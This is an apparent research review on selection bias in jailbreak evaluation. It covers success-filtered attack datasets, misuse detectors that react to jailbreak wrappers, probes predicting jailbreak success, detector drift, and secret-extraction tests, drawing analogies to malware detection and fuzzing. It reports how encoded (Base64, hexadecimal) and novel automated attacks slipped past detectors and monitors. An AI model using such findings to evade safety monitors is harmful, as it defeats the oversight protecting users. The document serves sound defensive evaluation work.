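| Request | Success rate if plain | Success rate if disguised | Share disguised among successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 10% | 30% | 75% |
| Mild | 20% | 60% | 75% |

Here the filter creates no false association, because each trait multiplies the success rate by the same factor regardless of the other trait. But it still raises the share of disguised attacks from 50% to 75%. A researcher who has only the successes can't tell which of the two examples is closer to the truth, because that requires knowing how many attempts of each kind failed.

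### Detectors that react to the wrapper

Some commercial detectors seem to respond to the jailbreak around a request more than to the harm in it. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, from the AI safety organisation CeSIA, reports a comparison run in January and February 2025. Its benchmark, BELLS, has 990 plain prompts, split equally between harmful, borderline and harmless, and more than 5,000 versions inside jailbreaks. Some of the specialised systems flagged harmful questions only when a jailbreak surrounded them. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard detected 0% of direct requests in some of the most dangerous categories, including malware and weapons of mass destruction. The systems also flagged harmless questions, such as a request for a hot chocolate recipe, when they were inside jailbreak templates.

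The specialised systems reacted to familiar wrappers but not to unfamiliar ones. LLM Guard did well against PAIR and DeepInception but detected none of the requests encoded in Base64 or hexadecimal. General-purpose models asked to classify each prompt as harmful or benign did better overall than the specialised systems.

Collider bias is one possible explanation, but the comparison didn't cover the systems' training data, so it can't establish the cause. Some of the products are also designed to spot jailbreaks rather than harmful topics, which makes a low score on direct requests less surprising. CeSIA replies that a company using such a filter needs it to handle both. Vendors may have changed their products since early 2025.

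The BELLS score doesn't penalise a system for flagging harmless requests in a jailbreak wrapper. It gives 25% of the weight to detecting harmful requests inside jailbreaks, 25% to detecting direct harmful requests and 50% to avoiding false alarms on plain harmless prompts. If the last part is the share of plain harmless prompts that the system lets through, a system that flagged every wrapped prompt and nothing else would score 75 out of 100. BELLS leaves out wrapped harmless requests on the grounds that they are ambiguous, but they would show whether a system detects harm or only the wrapper.

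### When stopping at the first success creates a pattern

Keeping the failed attacks doesn't remove every false association. *PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) collected 7,525 multi-turn attacks on four open models and kept both the successful and the failed ones. All the attacks used Crescendo, and 69.6% succeeded. The paper represented each message's content as a list of numbers, then measured how far and in what pattern the conversation moved from one message to the next. A classifier using these measurements separated successful attacks from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.991.

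Nearly all of this came from differences in conversation length. The software stopped an attack as soon as the grader marked a success, after 3.3 turns on average, while failed attacks used all eight turns. Removing the number of turns from the classifier's inputs made no difference, because the total distance travelled also grows with each turn. The classifier had learned to use the point at which each attack was stopped, which isn't available during a live conversation.

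When Ozmen and Majumdar compared only the first six turns of conversations that lasted at least that long, the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. The classifier still did better than chance with only the first two turns, whereas Llama Guard 4 did no better than chance on the shortened conversations.

The fairer comparison was also selective. It covered 2,926 conversations, 21.9% of them successes. These figures suggest that it kept nearly all the failures but only about 12% of the successes, because most successful attacks had ended before the sixth turn. The result therefore describes slow successes, and quick ones might be easier or harder for a monitor to recognise.

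### Predicting success for methods left out of training

Kirch and colleagues kept both successful and failed attacks, so they could test whether signs of success carry over from one attack method to another. They trained probes to predict whether an attack would succeed from the model's internal activations at the end of the prompt. For each model, they used equal numbers of successes and failures and set aside a random fifth of the attempts for testing. The probes were 70% to 89% accurate, depending on the model and the type of probe. But every attack method appeared in both the training and the test data, and most of the 300 requests probably did too.

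The researchers then took the ten most successful methods and left each one out of training in turn. Average probe accuracy ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the model and probe type. It was consistently above 70% only for Ministral, which had no explicit safety training. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks work through different features of the prompt and that the probes had not detected a universal sign of success.

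The drop is good evidence that a probe's accuracy on known methods doesn't carry over to new ones, but weaker evidence of why. The tests on held-out methods mostly used 300 prompts each, which suggests that they kept the natural mix of successes and failures. For a method that succeeds 40% of the time, always predicting failure would be 60% accurate, so the paper's 50% baseline for random guessing is too low. For one that succeeds more than 90% of the time, as AIM did on Ministral, always predicting success would beat any of the reported averages. It might also be that a probe still ranks successes above failures for a new method but has the wrong threshold. A few labelled examples of the new method could correct that, whereas a probe that had learned irrelevant features would need retraining. Reporting an AUROC for each held-out method would distinguish these two problems.

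Choosing the ten most successful methods was itself a selection, so these results may not apply to weaker ones. The choice was practical, because a probe has almost nothing to predict when a method rarely succeeds.

Kirch and colleagues also tested whether the probes had found causes of success or only correlates of it. While the models answered 100 plain harmful requests, the researchers shifted the models' internal numbers in the direction that a probe associated with success, and then in the opposite direction. With the most effective type of probe, the average rate of harmful answers rose from 21% to 41% in the first case and fell to 5% in the second. A purely accidental association would be unlikely to have such an effect. A researcher who finds suspicious patterns in a success-filtered set could check them with the same kind of experiment.

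### How a detector ages

Attack methods also change over time. For *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Huang and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

Retraining every week solved most of the problem, even when the detector supplied the labels for its own new training data:

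| Training | TPR at an FPR of 1% | TPR at an FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| First month only | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Weekly, with human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Weekly, with the detector's own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

Self-labelling depended on having enough human-labelled data at the start. When the first human-labelled batch covered one week instead of a month, the self-trained detector's TPR was 97.5% at an FPR of 1%, slightly lower than that of a detector that was never retrained.

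The way Piet and colleagues assembled their data probably made the attacks look more stable than they are. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from 76 templates on JailbreakChat, a website where users voted for prompts that worked. To simulate daily use, the researchers drew ten jailbreaks a day, giving better odds to templates that had many votes or were gaining them quickly, and combined each with a different harmful request. Each template therefore appears about 40 times on average, so a detector can do well in later months by recognising wording it has already seen. The votes also favour attacks that worked on the models of 2023.

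About 900 more jailbreaks came from a collection of prompts posted on forums and other sites. Its labels were too unreliable to use directly, so the researchers relabelled the prompts with keyword searches and by hand. Roughly a third of the 2,674 prompts that the collection's creators had called jailbreaks could carry any harmful request. The researchers discarded the rest, which included role-play written for a single purpose.

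A success filter also affected the harmless prompts, which came from WildChat. WildChat contains some jailbreaks, so to find them, Piet and colleagues ran every prompt on the open model Mistral-7B and read the roughly 1,200 prompts whose responses OpenAI's moderation service flagged. They found 54 jailbreaks. Any jailbreak that Mistral refused would have stayed in the data with the label "benign", so a detector's correct flag would count as a false alarm. An FPR of 0.1% allows only about 20 false alarms on 19,650 prompts, so a few dozen mislabelled jailbreaks could use up the whole allowance.

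When a response seems harmful, the study's second detector, an active monitor, separates the jailbreak from the request and tries it with ten other harmful requests to see whether Mistral answers those too. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful output but only 81.5% of all attempts. Since it doesn't flag attempts without a harmful response, these figures imply that about 85% of the jailbreaks in the collection worked on Mistral. In the large competitions against AI agents, only 3% to 6% of attempts succeeded.

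Piet and colleagues then tried two automated attacks that were absent from the collection. The table gives detection rates for the prompts that drew a harmful response:

| Attack | Detector retrained weekly | Active monitor |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 10% | 51% |
| GCG | 14% | 79% |

A detector that caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over ten months of gradual change missed most of the successful attacks of a new kind. The monitor did better because it tests what a prompt does and doesn't need similar earlier examples. But it depends on Mistral to confirm each jailbreak, so it could miss an attack that works only on the model it is meant to protect.

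## How computer security handles the same selection problem

Malware detectors also lose accuracy as attackers change their methods, and a poorly built test can hide the decline. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) retested Android malware detectors for which earlier papers had reported F1 scores of up to 0.99. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and TPR, and its maximum is 1.

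The researchers used 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. They made about 10% of them malicious, because estimates of the real share ranged from 6% to 18.8%. They then varied the training and test data for two well-known detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid:

| Training and test data | Malware share in both | Drebin F1 | MaMaDroid F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split of all three years | 90% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
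| Random split of all three years | 10% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015–16 | 90% | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015–16 | 10% | 0.58 | 0.32 |

A random split puts close relatives of the test malware into the training data, including some that appeared after the test malware did. The share of malware in the test set also affects precision. If 90% of the test apps are malicious, a program that labels every app malicious has a precision of 90% and a TPR of 100%, for an F1 score of 0.95. The scores of 0.94 and 0.96 in the third row are therefore hardly evidence that the classifiers can tell malware from benign apps.

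Fixing both faults also changed the ranking of the three detectors. MaMaDroid had the best published score but did worst in the realistic test, and a deep-learning detector did best, with an average score of 0.64.

Pendlebury and colleagues turned these findings into three rules. All training apps must be older than the test apps, benign and malicious apps must come from the same period, and the share of malware in the test must match the share in real use. Jailbreak researchers can adopt the first two directly. The third is harder to follow because AI companies' published flag rates mix real attacks with false alarms, so the share of jailbreaks among real requests is much less certain than the share of malware among apps.

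### Dropping samples when antivirus engines disagree

Malware researchers often label files with VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus engines on each file. Pendlebury and colleagues called an app benign if no engine flagged it and malicious if at least four did. They left out apps with one to three flags because either label could have put some detectors at a disadvantage. These apps made up about 13% of AndroZoo, their source collection.

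The 13% sounds small because most apps are benign. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia et al., 2025) reports that a threshold of four removes over 56% of the AndroZoo apps that at least one engine flags.

Removing disputed samples can make a detector look much better. In *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested detectors that watch what a program does on a user's computer. In their test set, 27.7% of the programs were borderline, meaning that 1 to 19 antivirus engines flagged them. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector's true positive rate was 49.5% on the full set and 66.9% without the borderline programs. Some of the gain may come from dropping harmless programs that look suspicious, since those cause false alarms.

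The size of the effect depends on the data. Chow and colleagues rebuilt two Android datasets with different thresholds. Lowering the threshold from 15 engines to 2 reduced a detector's average F1 score over time from 0.84 to 0.77 on one dataset, but made no statistically significant difference on the other. They recommend a threshold of two, which keeps more of the difficult malware while still requiring some agreement. *MalDICT* (2023), a collection of malware datasets, requires five antivirus products to agree for some of its labels. It acknowledges that this may cause selection bias, but argues that no other source can supply labels on that scale.

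Jailbreak researchers could copy this practice by running several graders and keeping only the attempts they all agree on. In the GCG experiment by Wan and colleagues, requiring all eight graders to agree would remove 11% of the responses but 81% of the real successes.

There is also better reason to rely on agreement among antivirus engines than among jailbreak graders. Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that engines' verdicts on a file become stable after about a year. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* points out that jailbreak graders apply different definitions of success. Their verdicts are therefore less likely to converge.

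A better option is to keep the difficult cases and report them separately. *EMBER2024* (2025), a dataset of 3.2 million files, includes a "challenge set" of malware that no antivirus product detected at first. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that the challenge set contains 6,315 files and that EMBER2024's standard detector, at a false positive rate of 1%, caught 94.48% of the ordinary test malware but substantially less of the challenge set. A jailbreak equivalent would contain successful jailbreaks that the usual graders missed. To build one, people would have to read responses that no grader had flagged.

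Some detectors receive only the difficult cases. The detectors that Kaya and colleagues studied run last, after simpler methods have dealt with the easy files. When the researchers adjusted an ordinary test set to match the mix of malware families that reaches this stage, the true positive rate fell from 93.2% to 63.2%. The harmless files at this stage are also difficult to classify. Updates to Microsoft's own antivirus program made up nearly 8% of them, and the detector could barely distinguish these from malware.

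AI companies use similar chains, in which a probe that uses little compute passes suspicious requests to a larger classifier. A test of the larger classifier should use whatever the probe passes on, including harmless requests and failed attacks. Selecting only successful attacks would give a different mix of requests from the one the classifier receives in use.

### How often reviewers find these faults

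In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) checked 30 papers from four leading security conferences for ten common faults. Sampling bias, where the data don't represent the real problem well, was at least partly present in 90% of the papers. Base-rate errors, which Axelsson had described two decades earlier, were fully present in 10%. Each of the ten faults affected at least 17% of the papers. Five affected more than half, but inaccurate labels and base-rate errors were not among them.

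These figures may be too low, because the reviewers gave authors the benefit of the doubt and didn't count a fault if a paper had narrowed its claims to allow for it. Of the 49 authors who answered a survey about the findings, 77% agreed that base-rate errors are frequent in security papers. Arp and colleagues chose the 30 papers as examples of successful work on a variety of topics, so the figures for those papers may not apply to the whole field.

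They also warn researchers never to remove samples with uncertain labels from test data, but this rule is evidently hard to follow even for someone who knows the reasons for it. Three of them had worked on TESSERACT, which removed such samples, and their own Android experiment used only malware that at least ten scanners had flagged.

Filtering apps by label can also bias which sources they come from. About 80% of the apps in AndroZoo come from Google Play, but 70% of those flagged by at least ten scanners come from Chinese app markets. A researcher who ignores this will probably end up with benign apps from one source and malware from another. When Arp and colleagues built a dataset like this, Drebin detected 96.4% of the malware. When they took the malware from Google Play too, it detected 84.6%. In the first dataset, one of the five most useful signs of a benign app was the web address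 play.google.com.

Chow and colleagues found an even larger effect. A detector scored an F1 of 0.94 when benign apps and malware came from different markets in both training and testing, but 0.08 when the test set swapped the two markets. Jailbreak datasets often have the same weakness, since the attacks may come from a jailbreak website and the harmless prompts from a curated set of instructions. Taking both from the same stream of real users' prompts would avoid this problem, but few of those prompts are jailbreaks.

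A newer review covers language models specifically. Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, examined 72 papers from security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. About half of the papers study the security of language models, and the rest use the models for tasks such as finding software bugs. Every paper had at least one of nine faults, and papers discussed only 15.7% of the faults that reviewers found in them. These are the faults most relevant to jailbreak tests, including partial and likely cases:

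| Fault | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version missing | 62 | 86% |
| Results extended to models that nobody tested | 34 | 47% |
| Detector or model may rely on irrelevant patterns | 22 | 31% |
| Labels from a language model without further checks | 15 | 21% |

The fault was fully present in eight of the 15 papers with unchecked labels. Evertz and colleagues report this as 15.3%, but eight out of 72 is 11%. The 15 papers are 21% of the 72, but that isn't the rate of unchecked labels among jailbreak studies, because many of the 72 papers didn't need a grader.

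A missing version number can make a set of successful attacks impossible to interpret. Evertz and colleagues ran 16 kinds of attack on two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 1,000 attempts on each. The success rate was 4.6% on one version and 16.1% on the other, and a file of attacks that "worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo" could come from either.

Both reviews show that related faults are common and that papers seldom discuss them. Neither counts studies that keep only successful attacks, so the reviews don't show how common success filtering is.

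### Repeated runs and distinct bugs

Fuzzers look for software bugs by running programs on huge numbers of random inputs and saving the ones that cause a crash. They resemble automated jailbreak searches in that most attempts fail, luck matters, and the tool keeps the successes.

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 32 papers on fuzzing and found problems in every evaluation. Nearly three-fifths of the papers seemed to compare single runs. To show why that matters, Klees, Ruef and colleagues compared a popular fuzzer, AFL, with an improved version, AFLFast, on a small program called nm. In one pair of runs, AFL found about 1,200 crashing inputs and AFLFast about 800. The medians of 30 runs were 400 for AFL and nearly 1,250 for AFLFast, which reverses the result.

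The length of a run can matter just as much. On another program, AFLFast had found nearly 40 crashes after 13 hours, while AFL had found none. After 24 hours, AFLFast had found 52 and AFL had found 39.

Klees and colleagues also checked how many different bugs the crashes represented. They took 57,142 crashing inputs that AFL's usual method had classed as unique, applied the program's later bug fixes one by one, and recorded which inputs stopped causing a crash. Nine fixes stopped all of the crashes. A second method of removing duplicates double-counted fewer bugs, but it could discard the only evidence of a rare bug.

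Repeating the whole experiment is equally useful in jailbreak research. It reveals more than replaying saved prompts, because a new search may find different attacks. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting the variation across complete runs, and treating differences as only descriptive when that variation isn't reported.

Counting distinct weaknesses is harder in language models than in software. A software repair usually changes a few lines, so researchers can see which crashes it prevents and group them together. Retraining a language model can change its response to many attacks at once, including unrelated ones, so attacks blocked by the same retraining don't necessarily share a weakness. Near-duplicates, like the 63 almost identical attacks in the prompt-injection competition, still suggest that the number of attacks overstates the number of weaknesses.

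A saved crash is also better evidence than a saved jailbreak. A crash generally means that the program has a bug, but a grader can mark a response as a successful jailbreak when it isn't one. In *JailMeter*'s comparison of graders, one called JailbreakRadar found 98.6% of the real successes, but only 29% of the responses it marked as successes were real.

### Planted bugs

A list of crashes can't show which bugs a fuzzer missed. *Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer, 2020) solves this by putting 118 real bugs from old bug reports back into current versions of seven widely used programs. A small check beside each bug records when the program reaches the faulty code and when an input meets the conditions that trigger the fault. *Magma* separately counts whether the fuzzer detects the fault, since not every bug causes a crash.

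*The Impact of Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) describes an updated version of Magma with 127 bugs. Three fuzzers ran on it for 24 hours and together reached 77 of the bugs and triggered 43. They reached the other 34 without triggering them, and never reached the remaining 50.

These results can show what would happen if a benchmark included only bugs that earlier tools had found. The last two columns are calculations from the published counts:

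| Fuzzer | Bugs triggered | Share of all 127 | Share of the 43 that any fuzzer triggered | Share of the 40 that AFL++ triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFL++ | 40 | 31% | 93% | 100% |
| Honggfuzz | 28 | 22% | 65% | 63–70% |
| libFuzzer | 10 | 8% | 23% | 18–25% |

The ranges allow for the three bugs that AFL++ missed but another fuzzer triggered. AFL++ scores 100% on the set of 40, although it triggered less than a third of the planted bugs. A new fuzzer that triggered 50 of the other 87 bugs and none of these 40 would be the best of the four, but it would score 0% on this set. A fuzzer that searches much like AFL++ would probably do well, because that kind of search can find every bug in the set.

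Benchmarks of successful jailbreaks have the same problem. If every attack in the set came from a program that rewrites requests, a defence against rewritten requests would do well, but the test wouldn't measure how well that defence stops attacks the program can't produce.

The bias can also go the other way. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) points out that developers may use AFL and fix what it finds before releasing a program. Bugs that AFL is good at finding will then be missing from a benchmark drawn from released versions, and AFL will look weaker than it is. Similarly, if a company trains its model to resist one attack method before release, that method will look weak in public tests even though it helped find real problems.

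Collecting bugs found by many tools reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. *FirmReBugger* (2026), a benchmark for fuzzers that test devices' built-in software, takes most of its targets from earlier studies and warns that this could favour the fuzzers in those studies. To limit this, it combines bug reports from many fuzzing projects and adds three new programs with 15 bugs. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) recommends creating artificial faults by making many small changes to a program, so that the faults don't depend on which bugs have already been found.

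Some planted bugs may be impossible to trigger in the new version of a program, so some of the 84 that no fuzzer triggered may not be real misses. Running fuzzers to confirm that a bug works can also favour bugs that fuzzers find easily, though Hazimeh and colleagues expect new discoveries to correct this over time. The programs also change, and 57 of the 138 bugs in an earlier version of Magma no longer fitted the current code. Jailbreak collections age too. Maple and colleagues note that some attacks in their benchmark are several years old and that the models in the original papers may have been easier to break.

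Jailbreak researchers can plant a secret in a model, much as one plants a bug in a program. Evertz and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and other models by putting a secret key in each model's instructions and telling it to keep the key confidential. They counted an attack as successful if the key appeared in the response. No grader has to decide whether an answer is harmful, and every model has a key to reveal. However, the check could miss a key given in an altered form, and a model that leaks a key won't necessarily help with a crime. Planted secrets are therefore useful for studying repetition and selection, but they are a poor substitute for tests with harmful requests.

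Magma's separate counts are easier to apply to jailbreak research. Instead of combining everything into a single success rate, a jailbreak study can record separately whether the prompt got past the filter, whether the model gave a forbidden answer, and whether the grader detected that answer.

Hazimeh and colleagues also designed their checks so that a fuzzer couldn't use them to guide its search. Many jailbreak searches lack this safeguard because the same grader guides the attack and then judges the result. Nguyen and colleagues advise using a separate grader for the final verdict where possible and disclosing any overlap. They disclose such overlap for two attacks in their own study.

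Anyone can download Magma and check its bugs. Maple and colleagues record in detail where each attack came from and how they validated it, but they withhold the operational details to prevent misuse, so outside researchers have to take more on trust.

### Separate results for successful and failed attacks

An adversarial example is an input, often an image, that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) introduced a detector that simplifies an image, for example by reducing the number of colours, and compares the classifier's output before and after. A large difference suggests someone has altered the image. The paper reports detection separately for examples that fooled the classifier and those that did not.

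The detector's design suggests that it will perform differently on the two groups. If an alteration fails, the classifier's answer is still right, and simplifying the image may not change that answer much. In an invented example, 80 of 100 altered images fool the classifier, and the detector flags 72 of those and 4 of the 20 failures. Its TPR is 90% on successes, 20% on failures and 76% overall. The overall rate is lower than the rate on successes because it counts 16 unflagged images as misses even though they did not fool the classifier.

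For jailbreaks, the overall figure can err in the other direction. It overstated how well Active Attention Probing stopped successful attacks on Llama, because most of the attacks the detector blocked would have failed anyway.

Researchers can split jailbreak results in the same way, but less cleanly. An altered image succeeds if the classifier mislabels it, which a program can check exactly. A grader has to judge whether a jailbreak succeeded, and its mistakes put some attempts in the wrong group. In the earlier example, a grader marks 185 attempts as successes, of which 90 are real. If a detector flags 60% of real successes and 95% of failures, and its errors are unrelated to the grader's, the published TPR on "successful attacks" would be about 78%, when the true figure is 60%.

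Some jailbreak studies already separate their results. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), which tests defences that inspect the prompt, reports how often a monitor raises an alarm, what share of actual jailbreaks it detects, and its false positives. Three people also checked a sample of the grader's labels, so readers can judge how reliable the split is.

Even with perfect labels, separate results describe only the attacks tested. *Feature Squeezing* limits its main claims to attackers who don't adapt to the defence, and the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) repeats that condition. An attacker who knows how the detector works can look for an image that fools the classifier both before and after simplification. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that stronger versions of existing attacks got past the detector with little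 visible change to the images. Results like this led researchers to test defences against attacks that adapt to them, and researchers have since begun testing jailbreak defences the same way.

Adaptive studies can also select for success. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing* averages its measurements of visible change over successful examples only. A jailbreak study does something similar if it averages the number of queries over successful searches. If half the searches succeed after 10 queries and the other half stop without success after 100, the average for successful searches is 10, but the attacker makes 110 queries per success.

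## Test designs that keep failed attacks or correct for dropping them

A study can report the 110 queries in that example only if it kept its failed searches. To keep the failures in a test of a defence, a team can run every attack both with and without it:

1. Fix the requests, attack methods, number of attempts, stopping rule and grader before seeing any results.
2. Run every attack without the defence and again with it, at the same settings and with the same number of attempts.
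3. Record both results for every attack, including the failures.
4. Count how many attacks changed from success to failure, and how many changed from failure to success.

In the earlier example of 1,000 attacks, the defence stopped 80 that had worked and let through 30 that had not. The success rate fell by (80 − 30) / 1,000, or 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.0 to 7.0. If the team had used different attacks with and without the defence, the interval would be about 2.7 to 7.3. Using the same attacks narrows the interval because an unusually strong or weak attack affects both success rates. Both intervals assume that the attacks are independent. If the 1,000 attacks cover only 50 requests, the uncertainty is larger, and the team should calculate it by resampling requests rather than individual attacks.

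Pairing also removes some of the grader's error. If the grader has the same TPR and FPR on both sides, then

measured difference = (TPR − FPR) × true difference.

The false positives cancel, and a grader with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% would show 85% of the true change. They don't cancel if the defence changes the style of responses in a way that causes more grading errors.

Maple and colleagues use pairing to measure the effect of attacks rather than of a defence. Their "resilience gap" is the share of safe responses to plain requests minus the share under attack. Both shares use the same requests, graders and criteria. The average gap was 7.57 points. They found that their graders tended to mark safe responses as unsafe, which affects the gap less than it affects either rate alone. Nguyen and colleagues advise keeping the result for each request, so readers can see which requests succeed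 without an attack and which succeed only with one.

The method requires two runs per attack for one defence, or 11 for ten defences that share a baseline. Beyer and colleagues show that small tests give imprecise results. If 75 of 150 requests succeed, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, even before allowing for randomness in the responses. They also argue that using a private subset of requests only shifts work to other researchers, who have to rerun their baselines on it. They recommend using the full dataset or, where that is impractical, a small subset that the dataset's creators have fixed in advance.

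A paired test of fixed prompts provides little evidence about attackers who adapt. To study them, a team can keep the search program and its budget the same, instead of the prompts, and run a separate search on each side of the comparison. The team then pairs results by request, because the two searches will usually end with different prompts.

### Sampling successes and failures separately

A team that can't rerun everything can divide its attempts into strata, which are subgroups that it samples and reports separately. It could divide them by attack family, by source model, and by whether the attempt succeeded on the undefended model. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 attempts succeeded. The team picks 200 successes and 200 failures at random and reruns them with and without the defence (the numbers are invented):

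| Earlier result | All attempts | Rerun | Succeed without the defence | Succeed with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1,000 | 200 | 140 (70%) | 40 (20%) |
| Failure | 9,000 | 200 | 7 (3.5%) | 7 (3.5%) |

To estimate the overall rate, the team weights each stratum by its share of all attempts:

overall rate = sum over strata of (share of the population × rate in the stratum).

With the defence, the weighted success rate is 0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × 3.5% = 5.15%. Without it, the rate is 10.15%, so the defence cut successes by 49%. Using only the former successes would give a cut of 71%, even with the undefended rerun as a control. Pooling the sample without weights would give a defended success rate of 47 / 400, or 12%, because former successes make up half the sample but only a tenth of the attempts.

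The test takes 800 runs instead of 20,000, but it is less precise. The 5.15% estimate has a 95% interval of roughly 2.8% to 7.5%, and nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the attempts that originally failed. Sampling 80 successes and 320 failures would narrow the margin of error from about 2.4 percentage points to 2.0. Mistakes in the original grading don't bias the estimate, because the original grades are used only to sort attempts into groups. The grader that scores the reruns still has to be accurate.

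Using too many strata leaves too few attempts in each to estimate its rate reliably. Ten attack families, five source models and two outcomes make 100 strata, so a sample of 400 attempts would put only four in each. A paper also needs to state which population its weights represent, such as all attempts in a contest or all attacks in a company's logs. A different population would need different weights, which could change the overall rate even if the rate in each stratum stayed the same.

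If a team samples each stratum in proportion to its size, a plain average is weighted correctly. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* samples requests this way, taking 100 of HarmBench's 400 in proportion to seven categories of harm. It also recommends reporting the ASR over requests for every configuration of an attack, the best and the mean of these, and the share of requests on which at least one configuration worked. Stratifying can't recover attempts that a team has already dropped. For example, the version of b3 with one attack from each source model was stratified only among recorded successes.

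### Weighting by the chance of selection

Inverse-probability weighting gives the same answer and also works when every attempt has a different chance of selection. It counts each sampled attempt as 1 divided by its probability of selection. In the example, the team sampled one in five successes and one in 45 failures, so each sampled success counts as 5 attempts and each sampled failure as 45. The estimated number of successes with the defence is 40 × 5 + 7 × 45 = 515 out of 10,000, or 5.15%.

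The method fails when a group had no chance of selection. A success-filtered set contains no failures to weight, and their weight would be 1 divided by zero, which is undefined. Very small chances of selection are a problem too. If the team had rerun only 9 of the 9,000 failures, each would stand for 1,000 attempts, and a single new success would raise the estimate by ten percentage points.

Weighting can partly correct a filtered benchmark. The Arena organisers kept up to nine successful attacks for each pair of scenario and model. If they chose at random, each of the nine attacks kept from a pair with 90 successes would get a weight of ten. Weights like these could restore the original mix of successes, but they could not recover the 97% of chats that were not recorded as successes.

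In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI combined 67 known techniques into more than 100 million possible attacks and tested two pools of them. A program drew 1,000 at random, spread evenly over 23 basic strategies, and an experienced attacker chose another 500 by hand. The chance of selection is known only for the attacks drawn at random. The team called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

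| Model | Universal attacks in the random pool | Universal attacks in the expert pool |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 385 of 500 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 231 of 500 (46%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |

The 6.3% is an estimate of the rate for a well-defined population, in which each of the 23 strategies has equal weight. The 77% applies only to the 500 attacks the expert chose, because nobody can calculate how likely the expert was to choose each one. The expert's pool was clearly better for finding weaknesses.

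### What case-control studies can and can't measure

Medical researchers often select people by outcome. In a case-control study, they recruit patients who have a disease and others who don't, and compare what the two groups were exposed to earlier. This is an efficient way to study a rare disease, because following healthy people until a few fall ill could take decades.

A jailbreak team could compare 200 random successes and 200 random failures in the same way. Suppose 120 of the successes and 60 of the failures used a disguise. The odds of a disguise are then 120 to 80 among successes and 60 to 140 among failures, which gives an odds ratio of 3.5. Examining all 10,000 attempts would give the same ratio on average, because sampling more heavily from one outcome multiplies both numbers in that outcome's odds by the same factor.

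In the sample, 67% of disguised attacks (120 of 180) succeeded, but this doesn't reflect their actual success rate because the team chose equal numbers of successes and failures. If the team knows from outside the sample that 10% of all attempts succeed, it can calculate that disguised attacks succeed about 18% of the time and plain ones about 6%.

A dataset filtered for success has cases (successful attacks) but no controls (failed attacks). If 60% of successful attacks and 30% of failed attacks used a disguise, the dataset would show only the first figure, so a reader couldn't tell whether disguise helps. The controls also have to come from the same pool of attempts as the cases.

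### Labelling in two phases

Two-phase labelling uses the same weighting to correct a grader. The grader first marks every output, and people then label random samples of both the outputs it flagged and those it didn't. Suppose it flags 600 of 10,000 outputs:

| Grader's verdict | Outputs | Labelled by people | Harmful in the sample | Estimated harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 | 300 | 150 | 300 |
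| Not flagged | 9,400 | 300 | 3 | 94 |
| Total | 10,000 | 600 | 153 | 394 |

The estimated rate is

0.06 × 50% + 0.94 × 1% = 3.94%.

The ASR over attempts is 6% based on the grader's labels. A team that corrected the false positives but ignored the unflagged outputs would report 3.0% and miss nearly a quarter of the harmful outputs.

Much of the uncertainty comes from the three harmful outputs in the unflagged sample, each of which represents about 31 in the full unflagged set. Finding two instead of three would give an overall rate of 3.6%, and finding four would give 4.3%. The exact 95% interval for 3 out of 300 is 0.2% to 2.9%, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 3.2% to 5.7%, and the grader's TPR from 52% to 94%, even if the estimate for the flagged outputs is exactly right. Uncertainty in that estimate adds about 0.3 percentage points either way to the overall rate. If the team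 labelled 900 more unflagged outputs and found harm at the same rate, the range for the overall rate would shrink to about 3.5% to 4.6%.

Begg and Greenes published this kind of correction in 1983 for medical studies that verify only some patients' diagnoses. Doctors seldom order a biopsy for someone whose scan looks normal, and *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that this makes a test seem better at finding disease and worse at clearing healthy people than it is. The correction assumes that, among patients with the same test result, those without a biopsy have the disease as often as those with one. It uses the proportions of verified patients with and without the disease to calculate the expected numbers for the rest, as described in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, Greenes and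 Begg reviewed 145 investigations from 1976 to 1980 and found that 26% had this bias without the investigators recognising it.

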